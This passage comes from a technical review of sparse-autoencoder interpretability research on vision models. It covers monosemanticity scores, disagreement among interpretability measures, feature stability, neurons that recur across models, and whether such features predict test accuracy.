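Without the second term, a wide autoencoder could copy the layer. In the two-neuron example, four units could hold the positive and negative parts of each neuron and reconstruct everything perfectly without finding A, B or C. Describing feature B would then take two active units with a total activity of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37, while a unit dedicated to B would need an activity of only 1. The penalty therefore favours the dedicated unit if every direction in W_dec has the same length.

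A top-k autoencoder instead enforces sparsity by keeping the k most active units for each input and setting the rest to zero. This k is unrelated to the k in c1 and c3. A Matryoshka autoencoder also has to reconstruct the layer from its first few units alone, then from progressively larger groups.

### What autoencoders have found in vision models

Researchers have found units for such things as barbers, dog shadows and faces in a crowd. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, used units from CLIP and another large vision model, DINOv2, to form hypotheses about the models' behaviour. A user can select part of an image, see which other images activate the same units, and work out what the model may be responding to.

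Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, counted units in DINOv2 that almost perfectly matched a broad category in a hierarchy of concepts. They found 479 among 491,520 autoencoder units and none among the 61,440 original ones. The autoencoder's larger number of units doesn't explain the difference, because 491,520 random directions produced only six matches. But the 479 are the autoencoder's best units, about 0.1 per cent of the total, so they don't show how well a typical unit matches a category.

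*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) introduced a monosemanticity score for individual units. The score averages the similarity of pairs of images, as measured by a separate network, and gives more weight to pairs in which both images strongly activate the unit. A unit that fires only for close-ups of koalas gets a high score, and one that fires for both phones and rulers gets a low one.

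In each of the five CLIP layers tested, the best original neuron scored 0.01. The best unit in an autoencoder of the same width scored between 0.57 and 0.86, and with 64 times as many units the best score reached 1.00, so both sparsity and extra units contributed to the improvement. But the scores of units overall peaked at four times the layer's width and then declined, so the best unit's score in a wide autoencoder is a poor guide to the scores of the rest.

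Greater sparsity also makes the reconstruction less accurate. A Matryoshka autoencoder limited to 20 active units reproduced 66.8 per cent of the variation in the layer's activations. With a limit of one active unit, the scores were higher, but it reproduced only 31.3 per cent of the variation.

To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 images that most activated each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. The majority answer matched the score 79 per cent of the time. The match rate was 55.7 per cent when the two units' scores were nearly equal and 93.5 per cent when they were far apart. But people saw only the images that activated each unit most strongly, which can be misleading.

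Changing a unit's activation gives more direct evidence that its direction matters. Pach and colleagues attached an autoencoder to the image-processing part of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. When they raised the activation of a pencil unit, a love poem LLaVA was writing gradually became a poem about pencils. They also asked LLaVA to describe a blank white image in one word while activating 1,000 units one at a time. The average similarity between its answer and the images that most activate the unit rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, ImageNet pictures have an average similarity of 0.283 with their correct class names and 0.185 with random ones.

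### Do measures of interpretability agree?

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that common measures of autoencoder quality mostly disagree. They trained three autoencoder designs on three vision models and three sets of photographs, which gave 27 combinations. One design, matching pursuit, picks a single direction at a time, subtracts its contribution and repeats.

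They also adapted an automated score from research on language models. A captioning model describes 16 patches of each image. A language model takes the captions and a unit's activations for five images and generates a hypothesis about what the unit responds to. It uses this hypothesis to predict the unit's activations on ten other images, five of which strongly activate the unit. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Shuffling the captions reduced the score to about zero.

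The table gives the average over the nine combinations for each design.

| Design | Units active | Variation reproduced | Monosemanticity score | Automated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 96% | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| Top-k | 20% | 94% | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 95% | 0.006 | 0.35 |

All three designs reconstruct the activations about equally well, but their automated scores differ by a factor of four, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee interpretable units. Matching pursuit ranks last on the monosemanticity score but first on the automated score. Across all 27 combinations, the two scores didn't correlate strongly with each other or with any of the standard measures.

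Part of this disagreement may come from how Chiaburu and colleagues calculated monosemanticity. Their formula divides by the number of image pairs rather than by the total weight of the pairs. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on a nearly identical 1 per cent of images and 0 on the rest. A weighted average would give it a score of about 1, but dividing by the number of pairs gives about 0.0001. The formula therefore gives sparse units low scores, which would explain why the scores in the table fall as the share of active units falls. Pach and colleagues print the same formula, but it could not produce their scores near 1, so they presumably normalised the weights.

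The autoencoders may also be unrepresentative. The top-k design kept about 2,460 of its 12,288 units active for each patch, whereas Pach and colleagues kept 20 active for each input. In the ReLU design, the largest overlap between any two directions was the same to four decimal places on all three sets of photographs, and close to what random directions would give. Training may have barely moved those directions from their starting values.

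The user study only modestly supports the automated score. Human and automated scores correlated at 0.62 over 14 images, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87, and the study covered only two units, one for branches and one for water. A low automated score can also reflect a poor caption rather than an uninterpretable unit. The results are a good reason to use more than one measure, but weaker evidence that vision autoencoders are uninterpretable.

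### Unstable directions and concepts with several dimensions

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can find different directions. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared autoencoders that were trained on a billion tokens and differed only in their random starts. About 64 per cent of features were stable with 64 active units and 56 per cent with 128, but almost none were with 256. Six statistics from a single training run predicted fairly well which features were stable, so researchers may be able to discard unreliable ones without retraining. These figures come from token data, and the rates for image classifiers may differ.

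Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) points to language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. A vision model could represent an object's viewing angle in a similar way. An autoencoder might split such a circle into several units, each covering only part of it.

Hindupur and colleagues show that each autoencoder design works best for concepts with a particular structure. A ReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. A top-k autoencoder can handle some curved boundaries, but it uses the same number of units for every input. If k is 3, it has too few units for a concept that needs six dimensions and more than enough for one that needs a single dimension. In experiments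 on artificial data and real activations, autoencoders missed concepts that didn't fit their design. A new design that accounted for both problems recovered some of the missed concepts.

An autoencoder can still find a real feature even if it misses others, and the steering experiments show that some of its directions affect a model's output. But the absence of a unit for a feature isn't evidence that the network lacks that feature, and counts of units from different designs aren't comparable.

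### Neurons that recur across models

Some neurons can still have a clear meaning in a network with superposition. Dravid and colleagues studied neurons that recur in independently trained models, which they call Rosetta Neurons. To find them, they showed the same images to two models and correlated the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other, position by position. They kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's closest match. For vision, they compared image generators with models from the OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio families, using 50,000 generated images.

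The number of recurring neurons followed a power law:

recurring neurons = c × Nᵅ

N is the average number of neurons in the two models, c is a constant that depends on the model families, and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both vision and language models. At α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has 10^0.6, or about four times, as many recurring neurons, so their share of the total falls to 40 per cent of what it was. The vision models ranged from about 40,000 to 600,000 neurons, and over that range the share would fall to about a third of its original value.

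The curves fit closely, with R² values around 0.99, but each vision family had only three to five model sizes, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it sounds. The controls are more convincing. Untrained networks had few matches and no trend with size, so a larger pool of neurons can't explain the growth. Loosening the matching rule produced more pairs but left the exponent in a similar range. Dravid and colleagues also matched two of the models on real photographs, and generated images gave about 93 per cent as many pairs as the photographs.

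They explain the power law as competition for limited space. In their model, a network divides a budget for isolating features so as to maximise:

Σᵣ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ κN

Features are ranked by importance, and the importance of the feature at rank r, wᵣ, is proportional to r^−β. The isolation score sᵣ measures how strongly the feature stands out from everything else in its best neuron, and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that each further improvement in a feature's isolation is worth less than the last. The best solution isolates only features above a cutoff rank r₀:

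sᵣ = (r₀ / r)^β − 1 if r < r₀, and 0 otherwise

The cutoff grows in proportion to N^(1/β), so an exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.67. Features below the cutoff stay mixed together differently in each network, so their neurons have no close match in other networks. With ten times the neurons, the budget is ten times as large but covers only four times as many isolated features. Each gets about 2.5 times as much isolation on average, which would explain why recurring neurons become more selective as models grow. Dravid and colleagues chose this formula for importance because it had worked in earlier theories, not because they had measured it.

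By GPT-5.4's judgements, recurring neurons in DINOv2 and the image generators became more selective as models grew, while the others became less selective, as in OpenCLIP. To test these judgements, Dravid and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to predict which of ten unseen images would activate a neuron. It was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The clearest example of selectivity comes from a language model, in which one recurring neuron was used to pick JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.98 out of 1. A non-recurring neuron whose top examples were also JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for random selection. Top examples alone would not have distinguished these two neurons.

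DINOv3 did not follow the power law. Its training adds constraints on internal activations, which may change how neurons divide up features. None of the vision models in the study were ordinary classifiers trained on labels, so the exponent for classifiers is unknown.

### Sampling a few neurons in a large model

A random sample of neurons becomes less informative as a model grows. The table shows what a random sample of 30 neurons would contain if 20 per cent of a small model's neurons recur and the exponent is 0.6.

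| Size of model | Share that recur | Average number in the sample | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 6 | 0.1% |
| 10 times the neurons | 8% | 2.4 | 8% |
| 100 times the neurons | 3.2% | 1 | 38% |

Choosing the highest-scoring neurons avoids this problem but makes models of different sizes harder to compare. A larger model has more recurring neurons, and they are more selective, so its top 30 would probably score higher even if it were no more accurate. The average over all its neurons could fall at the same time.

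Sampling a fixed percentage of neurons would remove most of the advantage of a larger pool in small networks, but it creates a different problem here. In the original model, the top 10 per cent could all be recurring neurons. In the model with ten times as many neurons, at least a fifth of the top 10 per cent would have to be non-recurring. To include the same proportion of the recurring neurons, the sample would have to grow at the same rate as they do, from 30 to about 120. None of this affects comparisons between models of the same size and design, where a measure like c1 works best.

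Researchers could also choose neurons that recur across models, rather than neurons that are selective. This needs no labels, but requires a second model and a lot of computation. Matching one pair of models took 4 to 192 hours of processor time, depending on their size. Dravid and colleagues did not test whether the number or selectivity of recurring neurons predicts accuracy among models of equal size.

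### Can autoencoder features predict test accuracy?

No published study appears to have used autoencoder features to predict a network's test accuracy. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses them only to flag individual images unlike the training data. Olson and colleagues found that classifiers built on autoencoder features handled unfamiliar kinds of images better than classifiers built on the original activations, but this doesn't show that the features can rank networks by test accuracy. Zhao and Zhang predicted the gap between training and test accuracy from sparse activity in the network's own neurons.

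*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) may be the closest attempt. It uses autoencoder activations to estimate how many features a layer effectively holds. The estimate fell when networks were trained with dropout and changed sharply during grokking, the delayed start of generalisation. Both results suggest a link with generalisation, but neither shows whether the estimate can rank networks by accuracy.

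The link between superposition and robustness is also uncertain. In the toy networks of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), the number of features per neuron correlated at about 0.99 with vulnerability to adversarial changes. But *Superposition as Lossy Compression* found that adversarial training can increase the number of features while making a network more robust.

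Researchers could test this directly by training autoencoders on the small networks that Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer used, then calculating c1 from autoencoder units instead of neurons. They would need to train several autoencoders per network from different random starts, because the ranking of networks would be unreliable if retraining an autoencoder changed a network's score as much as switching to another network did. The most informative comparison would include both residual and VGG networks, because the two types may spread their features over different numbers of neurons, which is where a score based on directions could improve most on one based on neurons.
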